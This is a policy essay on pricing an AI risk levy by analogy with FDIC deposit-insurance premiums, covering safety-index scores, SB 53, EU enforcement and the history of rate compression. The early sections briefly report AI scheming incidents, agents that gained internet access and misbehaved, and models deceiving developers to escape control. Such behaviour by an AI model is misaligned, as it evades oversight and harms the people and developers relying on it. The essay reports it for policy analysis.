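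Incident counts by outsiders don't rely on the developer, but they are biased against popular models. OraCore's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026* describes a study by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, that found 698 incidents of AI scheming among more than 180,000 transcripts shared on X. A popular model will appear more often in such a collection even if it is no more likely to misbehave. Trout and colleagues try to correct for this by comparing incidents with usage. A regulator doing the same for each developer would need to know how much people use each company's models, and for what.

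Even perfect incident counts would be a noisy measure of risk. If 12 serious incidents were split at random between two equally risky developers, one would have at least twice as many as the other about 39% of the time. With 120 incidents, this would happen less than once in 1,000 times. But incidents often share a cause. ITPro reports that OpenAI and Anthropic blamed much of their agents' behavior on small operational mistakes that gave the agents internet access. One such mistake can lead to many incidents, so OpenAI's 19 cases may come from far fewer separate failures.

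### Scorecards and forecasts

The *AI Safety Index* combines most of these measures. Its July 2026 edition uses 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged their grades into an overall score on a scale where an A is 4.0.

| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
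| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | F | D- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | F | F |

The large gaps between companies' scores look meaningful. Google DeepMind is 0.69 ahead of Meta and 1.36 ahead of xAI. If five reviewers graded every area and one of them marked a company a full letter lower throughout, the company's score would drop by only 0.2. The 0.01 gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud is too small to justify charging them different rates.

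The top three are harder to separate by risk than by overall score. They have the same grade for risk assessment and nearly the same for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling extremely capable AI. Much of Anthropic's lead comes from areas such as governance and information sharing. These areas may well affect the chance of a catastrophe, but nobody knows by how much, and the index gives each area equal weight.

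The score also partly measures openness. The institute says it has trouble telling a company with poor precautions from one that discloses little, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are true. It gives credit for answering its survey. Between the previous edition and this one, xAI fell from fourth place to seventh, and for the first time it did not return the survey. Its precautions may have worsened, but some of the fall could be due to missing information. If money depended on the score, every company would presumably answer the survey and choose its answers more carefully.

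The index ranked OpenAI first in risk assessment for its broad range of tests and its work with outside testers, but later events cast doubt on that ranking. The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, and most of OpenAI's published incidents happened in May or June. These incidents show how little even careful outside reviewers can see. They do not prove that the reviewers were wrong, because companies with worse grades may have had more incidents that nobody detected.

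Another option is to ask experts to forecast each company's chance of causing a disaster, as Trout's survey could. Most published forecasts give one figure for AI as a whole, so they do not rank developers. Forecasts for each company would draw on the same limited information as the index. An advantage of forecasts is that a regulator could test the forecasters on smaller events, such as which developers will have a serious security breach within a year. It could then give more weight to the forecasters with good records, though skill at predicting breaches may not extend to catastrophes.

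### What officials can see

A regulator with better access to AI developers might solve some of these problems. US bank examiners have the legal power to inspect a bank's records and question its staff, and they keep the resulting ratings confidential. Most public information about AI developers comes from the companies themselves.

SB 53 gives California officials more information about AI developers' risks. When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks, including how much outsiders were involved. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months. The law bans materially false statements about these risks, but developers write the summaries themselves, and none of these requirements lets officials examine a model or see the full assessment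 behind a summary.

The law's incident reports are unlikely to fill the gap. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But most categories of critical safety incident require a death, an injury, or harm from a catastrophe that has already happened. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to escape control, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The hospital data and the cryptocurrency wallet would apparently not qualify. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover OpenAI's recent incidents.

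*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends the reasoning behind SB 53, which is that companies have most of the expertise, so the law trusts them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence while the government checks their claims. The report accepts that, to check them well, California will have to get better at evaluating models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. It also leaves open how detailed a company's framework should be. The level of detail would matter a great deal for a ranking, because officials cannot easily compare five companies that have each decided what to describe.

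The European Union has powers closer to those of a bank examiner. Since August 2, 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and get access to them where necessary, and order changes, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) adds that the office can fine a company up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million. Developers can sign a voluntary code of practice, under which they send the office their safety frameworks and a report on each of their most capable models.

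The office is only beginning to use these powers. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Its evaluation unit has 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That might be enough to examine five developers closely, but the law covers many more companies. Legal powers also do not ensure that officials hear about problems promptly. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who led its work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post.

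Confidentiality would make developers more willing to share what they know. SB 53 already exempts incident reports from the state's public records law. The yearly public summary, due from 2027, will be anonymous and combine all companies' incidents, according to the copy of the statute at CounselStack. But secrecy is a bigger problem for AI than for banking. When a bank fails, investigators can check its old ratings to see whether supervisors missed something. If AI ratings were secret and no catastrophe ever tested them, a bad method could stay in use for years.

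### Sorting a handful of companies

A regulator may only need to sort developers into two or three classes rather than rank them precisely. It could do this using facts that are fairly easy to establish, such as whether a company has a full safety framework and whether outsiders test its models before release. According to the index, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral have not published a full framework, and xAI has no procedure linking a breach of its danger thresholds to its decisions about releasing models. A regulator does not need years of data to see these as bad signs. Charging everyone the same rate would also imply a judgment about risk, that these companies are as safe as Anthropic, which few people who had looked at the evidence would accept.

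The FDIC's first grid was also crude, but it sorted banks usefully. The FDIC had seen many banks with too little capital fail, but there is no comparable evidence that companies with published frameworks cause fewer disasters, though it is plausible that they do.

A coarse ranking by precautions would also probably put Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in the best class, even though they have some of the most capable models. A regulator could account for this by copying the FDIC's grid, with the capability of a company's models along one side and its precautions along the other. It could then fairly charge more to the less careful of two developers with similar models. But the grid would not show whether Anthropic was riskier than Mistral, because Anthropic has more capable models and Mistral has worse grades for precautions. To compare them, the regulator would need to know how much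 extra danger a given level of precaution offsets, which is almost what it would need to know to set a price.

With so few companies, every mistake would also be conspicuous. Suppose a regulator could pick the riskier of any two developers 80% of the time, which would be impressive. Among five developers, it would still get about two of the ten pairs wrong. An insurer of 9,000 banks makes far more mistakes, but few attract attention. A regulator would learn very little about its method from one disaster among five developers. Even a random ranking would have a one in five chance of putting the responsible company at the top, which would give it a perfect accuracy ratio.

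A developer that thought it was in the wrong risk class could sue. US courts can overturn an agency's decision if it is arbitrary or poorly explained, and a company paying an extra $500 million a year would have good reason to challenge its classification. The regulator would have to explain why it had drawn the line just above that company, without any record of disasters to support the choice. A state levy would also face federal opposition. Moses notes that a Justice Department task force is already targeting California's AI laws.

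Developers might also suspect the regulator's motives. Anthropic lost a contract with the Pentagon after refusing to allow unrestricted use of its model. If the federal government later gave Anthropic a worse rating than a more cooperative rival, the company could reasonably wonder whether the rating was based on safety, even if it was honest.

The risk of lawsuits would lead a regulator to favor measures that are hard to dispute. Computing power and revenue are the easiest to defend in court, but a regulator could learn almost nothing from them about how careful a developer is.

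## Why most banks came to pay nearly the same rate

To price risk, a regulator has to charge firms different amounts as well as rank them by risk. The FDIC could tell weak banks from strong ones reasonably well in 1993, yet until at least 2011 it charged most banks the same rate or rates within a few basis points of each other. This is called rate compression, which means that rates differ much less than the risks they should reflect.

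### The rates since 1993

The table draws mainly on the FDIC's *Historical Information on Assessment Rates* (2024) and gives annual rates in basis points, before adjustments. The last column covers the best-rated banks. Until 2016 these were the banks in the top cell of the FDIC's grid, later renamed Risk Category I. Since then they have been small banks with a composite CAMELS rating of 1 or 2.

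| Period | All banks, safest to riskiest | Best-rated banks |
|---|---|---|
| January 1993 to June 1995 | 23 to 31 | 23 |
| July to December 1995 (commercial banks) | 4 to 31 | 4 |
| 1996 to 2006 (thrifts from 1997) | 0 to 27 | 0 |
| 2007 and 2008 | 5 to 43 | 5 to 7 |
| January to March 2009 | 12 to 50 | 12 to 14 |
| April 2009 to March 2011 | 12 to 45 | 12 to 16 |
| April 2011 to June 2016 | 5 to 35 | 5 to 9 (small banks) |
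| July 2016 to December 2022 | 3 to 30 | 3 to 16 |
| Since January 2023 | 5 to 32 | 5 to 18 |
| Proposed in June 2026 | 3 to 30 (small), 4 to 31 (large) | 3 to 16 |

In 1993, a bank with $1 billion of deposits owed $2.3 million a year if it was in the best of the nine cells and $3.1 million if it was in the worst. The gap between those cells more than tripled from 1996, but this made little difference because about 95% of banks were in the best cell and paid nothing. In 2007 the FDIC began charging that group between 5 and 7 basis points, so the riskiest banks in it paid only $200,000 a year more than the safest for each $1 billion of deposits.

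The rate fell from 12 to 5 basis points in 2011 because the FDIC set its rates to raise about the same revenue from a new, broader assessment base.

Since 2009, the FDIC has also adjusted individual banks' rates based on how they fund themselves. A bank gets a discount of up to 5 basis points for long-term unsecured debt, because the holders of that debt lose money before the FDIC does. Some banks pay up to 10 basis points extra for relying heavily on brokered deposits. Until 2011, the FDIC also charged extra for secured borrowing, because secured lenders are repaid before the FDIC when a bank fails. With all adjustments, rates in 2010 could in theory range from 7 to 77.5 basis points.

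The scale for well-rated small banks became much wider in 2016, when the FDIC dropped the risk categories. But the total that banks pay suggests that most of them are still near the low end, so the wider scale does little to separate them. According to Sullivan & Cromwell, the FDIC estimates that taking 2 basis points off small banks' rates would save them about $917 million a year, or 7.5% of all assessments. This implies total assessments of about $12.2 billion and a combined base of about $4.6 trillion for small banks. The same arithmetic for large banks gives a base of roughly $17 trillion. The average rate across all banks is therefore about 5.7 basis points, on a scale that runs from 5 to 32.

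If no bank paid less than 5 basis points, banks paying 10 or more could hold at most about 14% of the total base. The actual limit is higher, because the discount for unsecured debt takes some banks below 5. Figures for community banks (commercial banks with less than $10 billion in assets) are similar. Summers, a risk specialist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, estimates that cutting their rates by 2 basis points would reduce their yearly bill from $1.6 billion to $1.1 billion. That saving of nearly a third implies that they were paying about 6 basis points on average.

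A low average rate might just mean that most banks are safe at present, so measuring compression requires comparing banks' rates with their risks.

### Fair rates and actual rates

The FDIC's count of bank failures from 1985 to 2000 makes a rough comparison possible. Suppose that each failure costs the fund 20% of the bank's assessment base, and that a bank's chance of failing is the same in each of the five years. If F is the share of banks in a cell that fail within five years, then:

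fair rate = 20% × [1 − (1 − F)^(1/5)]

In the best cell, 0.77% of banks failed within five years, so 99.23% survived. The fifth root of 0.9923 is 0.99845, so the yearly chance of failure was about 0.155%. A fifth of that is 0.031%, or 3 basis points.

In the worst cell, 28.84% of banks failed and 71.16% survived. The fifth root of 0.7116 is 0.9342, so the yearly chance of failure is about 6.6%. A fifth of that is 1.32%, or 132 basis points.

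The next table repeats the calculation for all nine cells and sets the results beside the rates that the FDIC charged, in basis points.

| Capital group and CAMELS rating | Fair rate | Charged in 1993 | Charged 1996–2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized, 1 or 2 | 3 | 23 | 0 |
| Well capitalized, 3 | 11 | 26 | 3 |
| Well capitalized, 4 or 5 | 28 | 29 | 17 |
| Adequately capitalized, 1 or 2 | 8 | 26 | 3 |
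| Adequately capitalized, 3 | 23 | 29 | 10 |
| Adequately capitalized, 4 or 5 | 61 | 30 | 24 |
| Less than adequately capitalized, 1 or 2 | 9 | 29 | 10 |
| Less than adequately capitalized, 3 | 29 | 30 | 24 |
| Less than adequately capitalized, 4 or 5 | 132 | 31 | 27 |

The fair rates for the best and worst cells are 129 basis points apart, but the 1993 rates were 8 basis points apart, about 6% as much. Banks in the best cell paid more than seven times their fair rate, and banks in the worst cell paid less than a quarter of theirs.

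The 1993 schedule overcharged banks in seven of the nine cells, though some only slightly, and undercharged only those in the two riskiest. From 1996, the FDIC undercharged banks in every cell except one, which held almost no banks. By its own count in 2000, the FDIC was guaranteeing almost $3 trillion for free. Even at 3 basis points, that guarantee would have been worth about $900 million a year.

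The assumed loss of 20% affects the level of the fair rates but not the ratio between them. If failures cost only 10% of the base, the fair rates would halve, to about 1.5 basis points for the best cell and 66 for the worst, and the worst cell's rate would still be about 43 times the best cell's. The 1985 to 2000 data also include an unusually bad crisis, which raises all the figures.

Another weakness of the method probably makes the compression look smaller than it was. The FDIC set rates every six months, so a healthy bank that deteriorated would have moved to a more expensive cell before it failed. Most of the failures counted against the best cell should therefore be attributed partly to worse ones. Banks in the worst cell probably failed soon after they landed there, rather than evenly over five years. Six-month failure rates would probably put the best cell below 3 basis points and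 the worst above 132.

### The floor and the ceiling in 1993

When the FDIC designed its first risk-based schedule, the fund for commercial banks had just been insolvent. *A brief history of reserves and premiums* (Feldman, 1998) explains that the 1991 act required the new premiums to raise as much as a flat rate of 23 basis points until the fund reached 1.25% of insured deposits. Most banks were in the best cell of the schedule, so most of the money had to come from them. If 90% of deposits had been in that cell and paid only 3 basis points, the other 10% would have needed to pay 203 for the average to reach 23.

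This explains why safe banks paid so much, but not why risky banks paid so little more. The FDIC could have added 20 basis points to every fair rate. Banks in the best cell would still have paid 23 basis points, and those in the worst would have paid 152.

The FDIC kept the top rate down because, Garnett and colleagues report, it expected larger premiums to cause "disruption and hardship" at banks that were already in trouble. It was also a public body and the only insurer that banks could use. A private insurer can quote a high price or drop a customer without ending the customer's business, because the customer can go to another insurer. A bank that cannot afford the FDIC's premium is in effect forced to close.

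This fear was reasonable for banks in the worst cell. For a bank with $1 billion of deposits and only $30 million of capital left, a rise from 31 to 132 basis points would cost another $10.1 million a year, a third of its capital. If the bank's failure would cost the fund $200 million, the higher premium is worth collecting only if it adds less than about 5 percentage points to the bank's chance of failing that year. The extra charge could easily cause a bank that weak to fail.

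The argument is weaker for banks in between. An adequately capitalized bank with a CAMELS rating of 3 was unlikely to collapse soon, yet from 1996 it paid 10 basis points when its fair rate was 23. Paying the fair rate would have cost it another $1.3 million a year on $1 billion of deposits.

The need to refill the fund raised the lowest rate, and concern for weak banks held down the highest, leaving only 8 basis points between them. The FDIC knew it was overcharging safe banks somewhat. It described the narrow range as a reasonable preliminary step away from a flat rate.

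### One class for nearly every bank

Banks were bunched together on the rate scale, which made its width matter more. The FDIC expected from the start that most banks would land in the best cell and worried that they would then have little financial reason to be more careful. Disagreement over how to identify the very safest banks was one obstacle to giving them their own, cheaper class.

The need for revenue was the other obstacle. As long as the fund needed a fixed sum, any discount for the safest banks meant higher rates for all the others, including the weak banks the FDIC was trying to protect. Splitting the best cell would have been much easier if the fund could have collected less in total.

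### How the rate fell to zero

The commercial banks' fund reached 1.25% at the end of May 1995, and the FDIC soon cut the rate for the best cell from 23 to 4 basis points. According to the FDIC's *Assessment Rate Cases and Outlook for DIF*, the board lowered that rate to zero in November, starting in January 1996. About 92% of banks then owed only the legal minimum of $2,000 a year.

The FDIC stopped charging most banks, apart from a $2,000 minimum, before Congress required it to. It had limited choice, because the 1991 act required it to hold the fund at its target and hardly any banks were failing. The Deposit Insurance Funds Act, passed in September 1996, removed the minimum. It also barred the FDIC from charging well-capitalized, highly rated banks as long as the fund was at or above 1.25%, even if the FDIC thought some of those banks were taking too much risk.

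Thrifts show how much a firm's premium could depend on the balance of its insurance fund. Their fund was separate from the banks' and still below its target, so they kept paying between 23 and 31 basis points through most of 1996. A thrift with the best rating and $500 million of deposits owed $1.15 million a year, while a bank of the same size and rating owed $2,000. Institutions therefore had a reason to move deposits from the thrift fund to the bank fund. Congress ended the difference by charging thrifts a one-time 65.7 basis points to fill their fund, after which they paid nothing too.

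In its 2000 options paper, the FDIC described the result as "a penalty system for the few, rather than a priced service for all." A bank with $100 billion of deposits and a complicated business could owe nothing, the same as the smallest and most cautious local bank.

The reasoning behind the 1996 law makes sense if premiums exist only to fill a fund, because a full fund needs no more money. But if premiums are also meant to discourage risk, it makes little sense, because a bank that starts making dangerous loans is just as dangerous whether or not other banks filled the fund in the early 1990s.

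### Banks that had never paid

The law also let new banks rely on a fund they had not helped to build. By March 2000, 844 banks and thrifts that had opened since the funds reached their targets held more than $44 billion of insured deposits. Keeping the reserve ratio at 1.25% for those deposits took $550 million, all of it from older institutions. In 2005, the FDIC's chairman, Donald Powell, told Congress that more than 1,100 new banks had insurance on $262 billion of deposits but had never paid a premium. If that whole sum was insured, reserves for it at the same ratio would have been about $3.3 billion.

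Established banks could also free-ride by growing. Between the end of 1995 and the end of 1999, one bank's insured deposits grew from $19 million to $1.2 billion without it buying another bank, while a second bank's fell from $763 million to $423 million. The second bank had paid the FDIC far more in total during the 1990s, although the first had almost three times the insured deposits by the end of 1999.

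In early 2000, an investment company announced that it would move customers' money into insured accounts at banks it owned. Press reports suggested that as much as $100 billion might move, which would have cut the reserve ratio by 5 basis points without adding any money to the fund. About $12 billion arrived in one quarter. If such deposits had pushed the ratio below 1.25%, every bank might have had to start paying premiums again.

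This would have been unfair even if new banks had been no more likely to fail than established ones.

### What the 2006 reforms changed

The FDIC asked Congress in 2001 for the power to charge every bank, and Congress granted it in February 2006, in the Federal Deposit Insurance Reform Act. The act let the FDIC charge risk-based premiums however full the fund was. It also replaced the fund's fixed target of 1.25% with a range from 1.15% to 1.5%.

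To address past unfairness, the act gave older banks one-time credits totaling about $4.7 billion for premiums they had already paid. The FDIC had considered charging fast-growing banks an extra premium, but decided that the credits dealt well enough with banks' growth during the years when insurance was free.

The act also changed what happened to surplus money. If the fund passed 1.35%, the FDIC generally had to pay half of the excess back to banks as dividends, and it had to pay back everything above 1.5%. Dividends let an insurer return money while still charging for risk, since a risky bank can keep paying more than a safe one even if both receive dividends.

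The FDIC then set the range of rates within Risk Category I. Its data on past failures and losses supported a difference of about 4 basis points between the safest and riskiest banks in the category, but it chose 2. It set the formula so that about 45% of the category would pay the minimum rate and 5% the maximum. In 2009, it widened the difference to 4 basis points and reset the formula. Based on its latest data, about 25% of small banks in the category would have paid the minimum and 15% the maximum.

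The FDIC was still cautious about charging the weakest banks. It acknowledged that its rates for Categories II to IV were well below the historical cost of failures in those categories. During the crisis, Category IV banks failed so often that the method used above gives a fair rate of about 340 basis points. The FDIC charged them between 43 and 50 basis points before adjustments.

The spread in rates also still depended on the size of the fund. When the reserve ratio passed 1.15% in 2016, a lower schedule took effect. According to ABA Banking Journal's *FDIC Insurance Fund Reaches Critical Milestone* (2016), rates fell by 2 basis points for banks paying the lowest rates and by up to 5 for those paying the highest. The riskiest banks got the largest cut in basis points because the fund had more money, not because they had become safer.

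### The defense of narrow rates

The FDIC had reasons besides caution for keeping rates within Category I close together. A narrow range makes bills predictable, which helps banks budget. The lowest and highest rates were 2 basis points apart, so a bank with $1 billion of deposits could see its annual bill change by no more than $200,000 while it stayed in the category. The FDIC also pointed out that, because its risk measures were imperfect, a wider range could lead it to charge some banks far too much or too little for their true risk. Starting with small differences was sensible because the FDIC had never before charged these banks different rates.

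The point about error is right for an individual bank but weaker for a whole class. The failure rate of a class already reflects the FDIC's mistakes, since some banks in the class were safer than the FDIC judged and some were riskier. If 29% of a class fails, a premium rate based on 29% is correct on average, however poorly the FDIC sorted the banks. Poor sorting brings the failure rates of different classes closer together, which already brings the fair premium rates closer, so it does not justify narrowing the gap between them further.

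Hindsight suggests that 2 basis points was too little. Failure rates in the crisis years imply fair rates of about 2 basis points for the safest quarter of Category I and 19 for the riskiest. That comparison is harsh, because a rate meant to last through good and bad years should not match the worst years alone. But the FDIC already had an estimate of 4 basis points, based on earlier data, when it chose 2.

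The best defense of a narrow range of rates is that regulators always had other ways to control risky banks. Examiners visited weaker banks more often, and regulators had to restrict a bank's activities as its capital fell. A supervisor who can forbid a dangerous loan does not need to discourage it with a higher premium. This is a good reason to tolerate low rates in the worst cells, where supervisors were already heavily involved, but not to treat 95% of banks alike, since supervisors mostly left those banks alone.

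### The cuts proposed in 2026

The latest rate changes again followed the state of the fund. Insured deposits grew so fast during the pandemic that the reserve ratio fell below its legal minimum of 1.35% in 2020. In response, the FDIC's *Assessments, Revised Deposit Insurance Assessment Rates* raised every bank's rate by 2 basis points from January 2023. The ratio rose back above the minimum in 2025 and had reached 1.43% by early 2026.

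In June 2026, the FDIC proposed reversing the 2-basis-point increase for small banks and half of it for large banks. Large banks could also earn a separate discount by making themselves easier to sell if they failed. The three-member board voted unanimously, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FDIC proposes to adjust assessment methodologies, rate schedules* (2026), and the FDIC expects the changes to save banks about $4 billion a year, roughly a third of what they now pay for deposit insurance.

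The proposal does not appear to be final yet. Comments were due by August 31. EconoTimes' *FDIC Board Approves Custodial Deposit Rulemaking and 2027 Ratio Notice* (2026) reports board votes from November 17, but they were on other subjects.

The 2023 increase and the proposed cut both leave the difference in rates between safe and risky banks of the same type unchanged. Small banks' rates would still span 27 basis points from one end of the scale to the other. In this respect the cut is much less damaging than the one in 1996. A small bank at the bottom of the scale would still have an initial rate of 3 basis points, which happens to match the fair rate calculated above for the best cell.

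The reasons given for the cut had little to do with risk, however. The FDIC's chairman, Travis Hill, argued that assessments divert money from lending and investment to finance the federal government, according to Bloomberg's *FDIC’s Hill Plans Cuts to Bank Deposit Insurance Fund Fees* (2026). He kept the long-term target of 2% but accepted that the fund would take longer to reach it. ICBA's *FDIC Proposes Reducing DIF Assessments for Community Banks* notes that the association, which represents community banks, had long wanted a reduction once the fund reached 1.35%. These reasons don't make the cut a mistake, but they do suggest that companies have their best argument for paying less into a fund when it reaches its legal minimum.

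### Which pressures an AI levy would face

An AI levy would have the same problem if its purpose were to build a fund for victims. Suppose Congress set a target of $50 billion and five developers paid a total of $5 billion a year. If nothing went wrong, the fund would be full after ten years. The models trained in the eleventh year might be far more dangerous than those trained in the first, but developers would ask why they had to keep paying into a full fund. A corrective charge would continue, because each developer's bill would depend on the risk it is creating now. New developers also couldn't free-ride as new banks did, because they would pay for their own risk from the start and there would be no old fund to share.

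Years without major losses would weaken support for either kind of charge. Congress made deposit insurance free for most banks when very few were failing, even though more than a thousand had failed within the previous decade. An AI catastrophe may never happen, either because a levy works or through luck, and legislators may then forget why they passed the levy.

In AI, governments would probably worry about burdening strong developers, as bank regulators worried about burdening weak banks. A government that sees its leading AI company as an asset in a contest with China will hesitate to charge that company billions of dollars more than a foreign rival pays. The levy might also be highest for the company with the most capable models, which is the one the government would least like to slow down.

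The FDIC had a better excuse for undercharging risky banks than a government would have for undercharging risky AI developers. The FDIC insures against bank failure, so a premium that ruins a bank can cause the loss it was meant to cover. Driving a developer out of business does not cause an AI catastrophe, and may prevent one. Friedman worries, however, that a bankrupt developer's technology could pass to a less scrupulous owner. That is a reason to control the sale of a failed company's models, but only a weak reason to charge the company less while it is operating.

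Nearly all AI developers are also likely to end up in one risk class. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were all placed in the best class, they would pay the same rate for each unit of size, and their levies would differ only with their size.

AI developers would lobby harder than banks do, because each would have more at stake. The cut proposed in 2026 would save banks $4 billion a year, spread over thousands of them. The same saving divided among five developers would be worth $800 million a year to each, enough for any one of them to fund a very large lobbying effort alone.

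Developers, on the other hand, would not all want the same thing, whereas in 1996 nearly every bank was in the best cell and gained from a rate of zero. A developer that expected the best safety rating would want the riskiest developers to pay much more, because that would burden its competitors. All five developers would presumably agree on a lower total, but they might fight over how much their rates should differ. That disagreement would help keep the rates different only if at least one developer was confident about its own rating. If each feared that it could be rated worst the next year, all of them might prefer to pay the same.

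### Rules that might keep rates apart

If Congress required a regulator to charge the riskiest class at least a stated amount more than the safest, most banks could still pay the same rate. The schedule in force from 1996 to 2006 had a gap of 27 basis points between its best and worst cells, so it would have met most such rules, even though 95% of banks paid nothing.

A better rule would also limit how much of the industry could share one rate. The FDIC did something like this in 2006, when it aimed to have 45% of Category I banks pay the minimum rate. With five developers, though, a quota would sometimes force the regulator to invent differences between them. A continuous scale, on which the rate rises a little with each point of a safety score, needs no quota, but it still depends on the regulator being willing to give developers different scores.

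Another possibility is to collect two separate charges. One would fill the fund at a uniform rate and stop when the fund was full. The other would depend only on risk and would never stop. In 1993, each bank would have paid a uniform 20 basis points plus its fair rate, with some limit for the weakest banks. When the fund filled up in 1995, the uniform charge would have ended, and banks in the best cell would have kept paying about 3 basis points. The argument that a full fund needs no more money would not have applied to the risk charge.

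The government could also give back what the risk charge raises, so that nobody could call it a way of raising revenue. The FDIC's options paper in 2000 described a version of this, in which a bank's payments would have one part that priced its risk and another that reflected its claim on the fund. Here is how equal rebates might work for five developers of the same size, in millions of dollars a year:

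| Developer | Risk charge | Rebate | Net payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 400 | −300 |
| B | 200 | 400 | −200 |
| C | 300 | 400 | −100 |
| D | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| E | 1,000 | 400 | 600 |

The industry as a whole pays nothing, but E is still $900 million a year worse off than A, which is the difference between their charges. Three of the five receive money, so they have a reason to defend the system against the other two.

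With so few developers, equal rebates weaken the incentive to become safer, an effect that would hardly be noticeable among thousands of banks. If E became safer and halved its charge to $500 million, the total would fall by $500 million and each developer's rebate, including E's, would fall by $100 million. E would therefore save only $400 million. The regulator could fix this by dividing each developer's payment among the other four. E's charge would then not affect its own rebate, and E would save the full $500 million.

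Rebates have other drawbacks. Developers would gain whenever a rival got a worse rating, so they would have a reason to exaggerate each other's faults. If the companies differed in size, the rebates would have to be proportional to size, or a large developer could gain by splitting itself in two. And since the industry would get all its money back, the levy would encourage developers to be more careful than their competitors but would not discourage the industry as a whole from building dangerous models. A government that also wanted fewer dangerous models built would have to keep some of the money.

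If a developer could not afford its charge, the regulator could accept delayed payment or shares in the company instead of lowering the rate. The owners would still bear the cost, but the company would not need cash immediately. This would work less well for a developer close to bankruptcy, whose shares might soon be worthless.

Any of these rules would restrain a regulator more than it would restrain Congress, which can abolish a minimum spread a year after setting it. In 1996, Congress banned most of the charges it had made compulsory in 1991. The FDIC recommended ending that ban in 2001, but most banks didn't begin to pay again until 2007.

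## Whether a price difference changes what firms do

Even if a regulator manages to charge risky developers more than safe ones, the levy will reduce risk only if developers would rather become safer than pay. That depends on how much becoming safer would lower a developer's bill, and the reduction can be very small even when the bill is large.

Under the FDIC's 1993 rates, a bank with $1 billion of deposits would have saved only $800,000 of its $3.1 million bill by moving from the worst risk category to the best. A levy that charged a safe developer $50 million and a risky one $150 million would raise much less than one that charged both $500 million, but only the first would let the risky developer save money by becoming safer.

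A uniform charge can still affect how much of an activity firms do. If every large training run carried a $500 million levy, companies would train fewer models. But a company that went ahead would owe the same amount however careful it was.

Shoukry (2024), in *Insurance Pricing, Distortions, and Moral Hazard*, gives a condition that a risk-based premium has to meet. In slightly simpler notation it is:

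π(risky, high) < π(safe, low)

Here π is the bank's yearly profit, the first word in brackets is how the bank behaves, and the second is the premium it pays. The price difference changes the bank's behavior only if the bank earns less by staying risky and paying the high premium than by becoming safe and paying the low one.

Suppose a bank paying the low premium would earn $10 million a year if it were risky and $9.6 million if it were safe. A $300,000 surcharge for risky banks would leave it with $9.7 million, so it would stay risky and pay. A $500,000 surcharge would leave it with $9.5 million, so it would earn more by becoming safe. But if it could avoid half of that surcharge, perhaps by replacing some deposits with borrowing that the FDIC did not charge for, it would keep $9.75 million and stay risky.

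### Two prices for the same insurance

Economists rarely see similar banks paying different premiums, because a bank that pays more is usually riskier. An exception came in late 1995 and 1996, when most members of the banks' insurance fund paid little or nothing while equally safe members of the thrifts' fund still paid 23 basis points. Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, told Congress that the gap cost thrift-fund members about $1.4 billion a year, or 18% of their 1994 pretax income.

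Shoukry, an economist at the FDIC, compared 565 members of the thrift fund with 539 members of the bank fund that had closely resembled them before the premium gap opened. Over the gap's first year, thrift-fund members' return on assets fell by about 16.5 basis points relative to the others, or about a fifth of their earlier return. The decline was this large even after everything they did to avoid the higher premiums.

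Among other things, many thrift-fund members replaced deposits with loans from the Federal Home Loan Banks, which are government-sponsored lenders. The FDIC did not then charge premiums on these loans. Thrift-fund members' deposits fell by 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points as a share of their liabilities, relative to bank-fund members.

Some institutions that held deposits insured by both funds exploited a flaw in the rules on selling deposits. In mid-1995, Home Savings of America sold more than $8 billion of deposits to another bank, Greenpoint. The deposits on which Home Savings owed the thrift fund's higher rate fell by about $7 billion, but those on which Greenpoint owed it rose by only about $3 billion. About $4 billion of deposits were apparently no longer charged that rate, which saved about $9 million a year at 23 basis points.

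Other companies applied for bank charters and planned to entice their own customers to move their deposits to the cheaper fund. The chairman of TCF, one of these companies, complained that TCF paid $10 million to $12 million a year on $5 billion of deposits, while Bank of America paid $2,000 on about $200 billion.

Thrift-fund members also tried to earn the money back by holding less cash, buying fewer securities and making more loans, which pay more interest but are harder to sell quickly. Shoukry found no strong evidence that the loans themselves were worse, but the higher charge had increased one kind of risk by leaving the institutions less able to meet sudden withdrawals. A thrift could not get into the cheaper fund by becoming safer, so it had good reason to look for other ways to cover the cost. *Do Deposit Insurance Premiums Affect Bank Risk-Taking?* (Karels and Weber, 2004) examines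 a similar worry, that raising premiums may itself lead banks to take more risk.

### Did steeper premiums make banks safer?

These results come from the difference in the level of premiums, but Shoukry also used a difference in how steeply premiums rose with risk. During the gap, rates ranged from 0 to 27 basis points in the bank fund and from 23 to 31 in the thrift fund, so a weak institution could generally save more by improving if it belonged to the bank fund.

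Bank-fund members outside the cheapest class were more likely than their counterparts in the other fund to move into a cheaper class during the gap and just before it. Bank-fund members already in the cheapest class were less likely than their counterparts to leave it. In most other quarters, the funds did not clearly differ. Shoukry concludes that even fairly small premium differences can change how much risk banks take.

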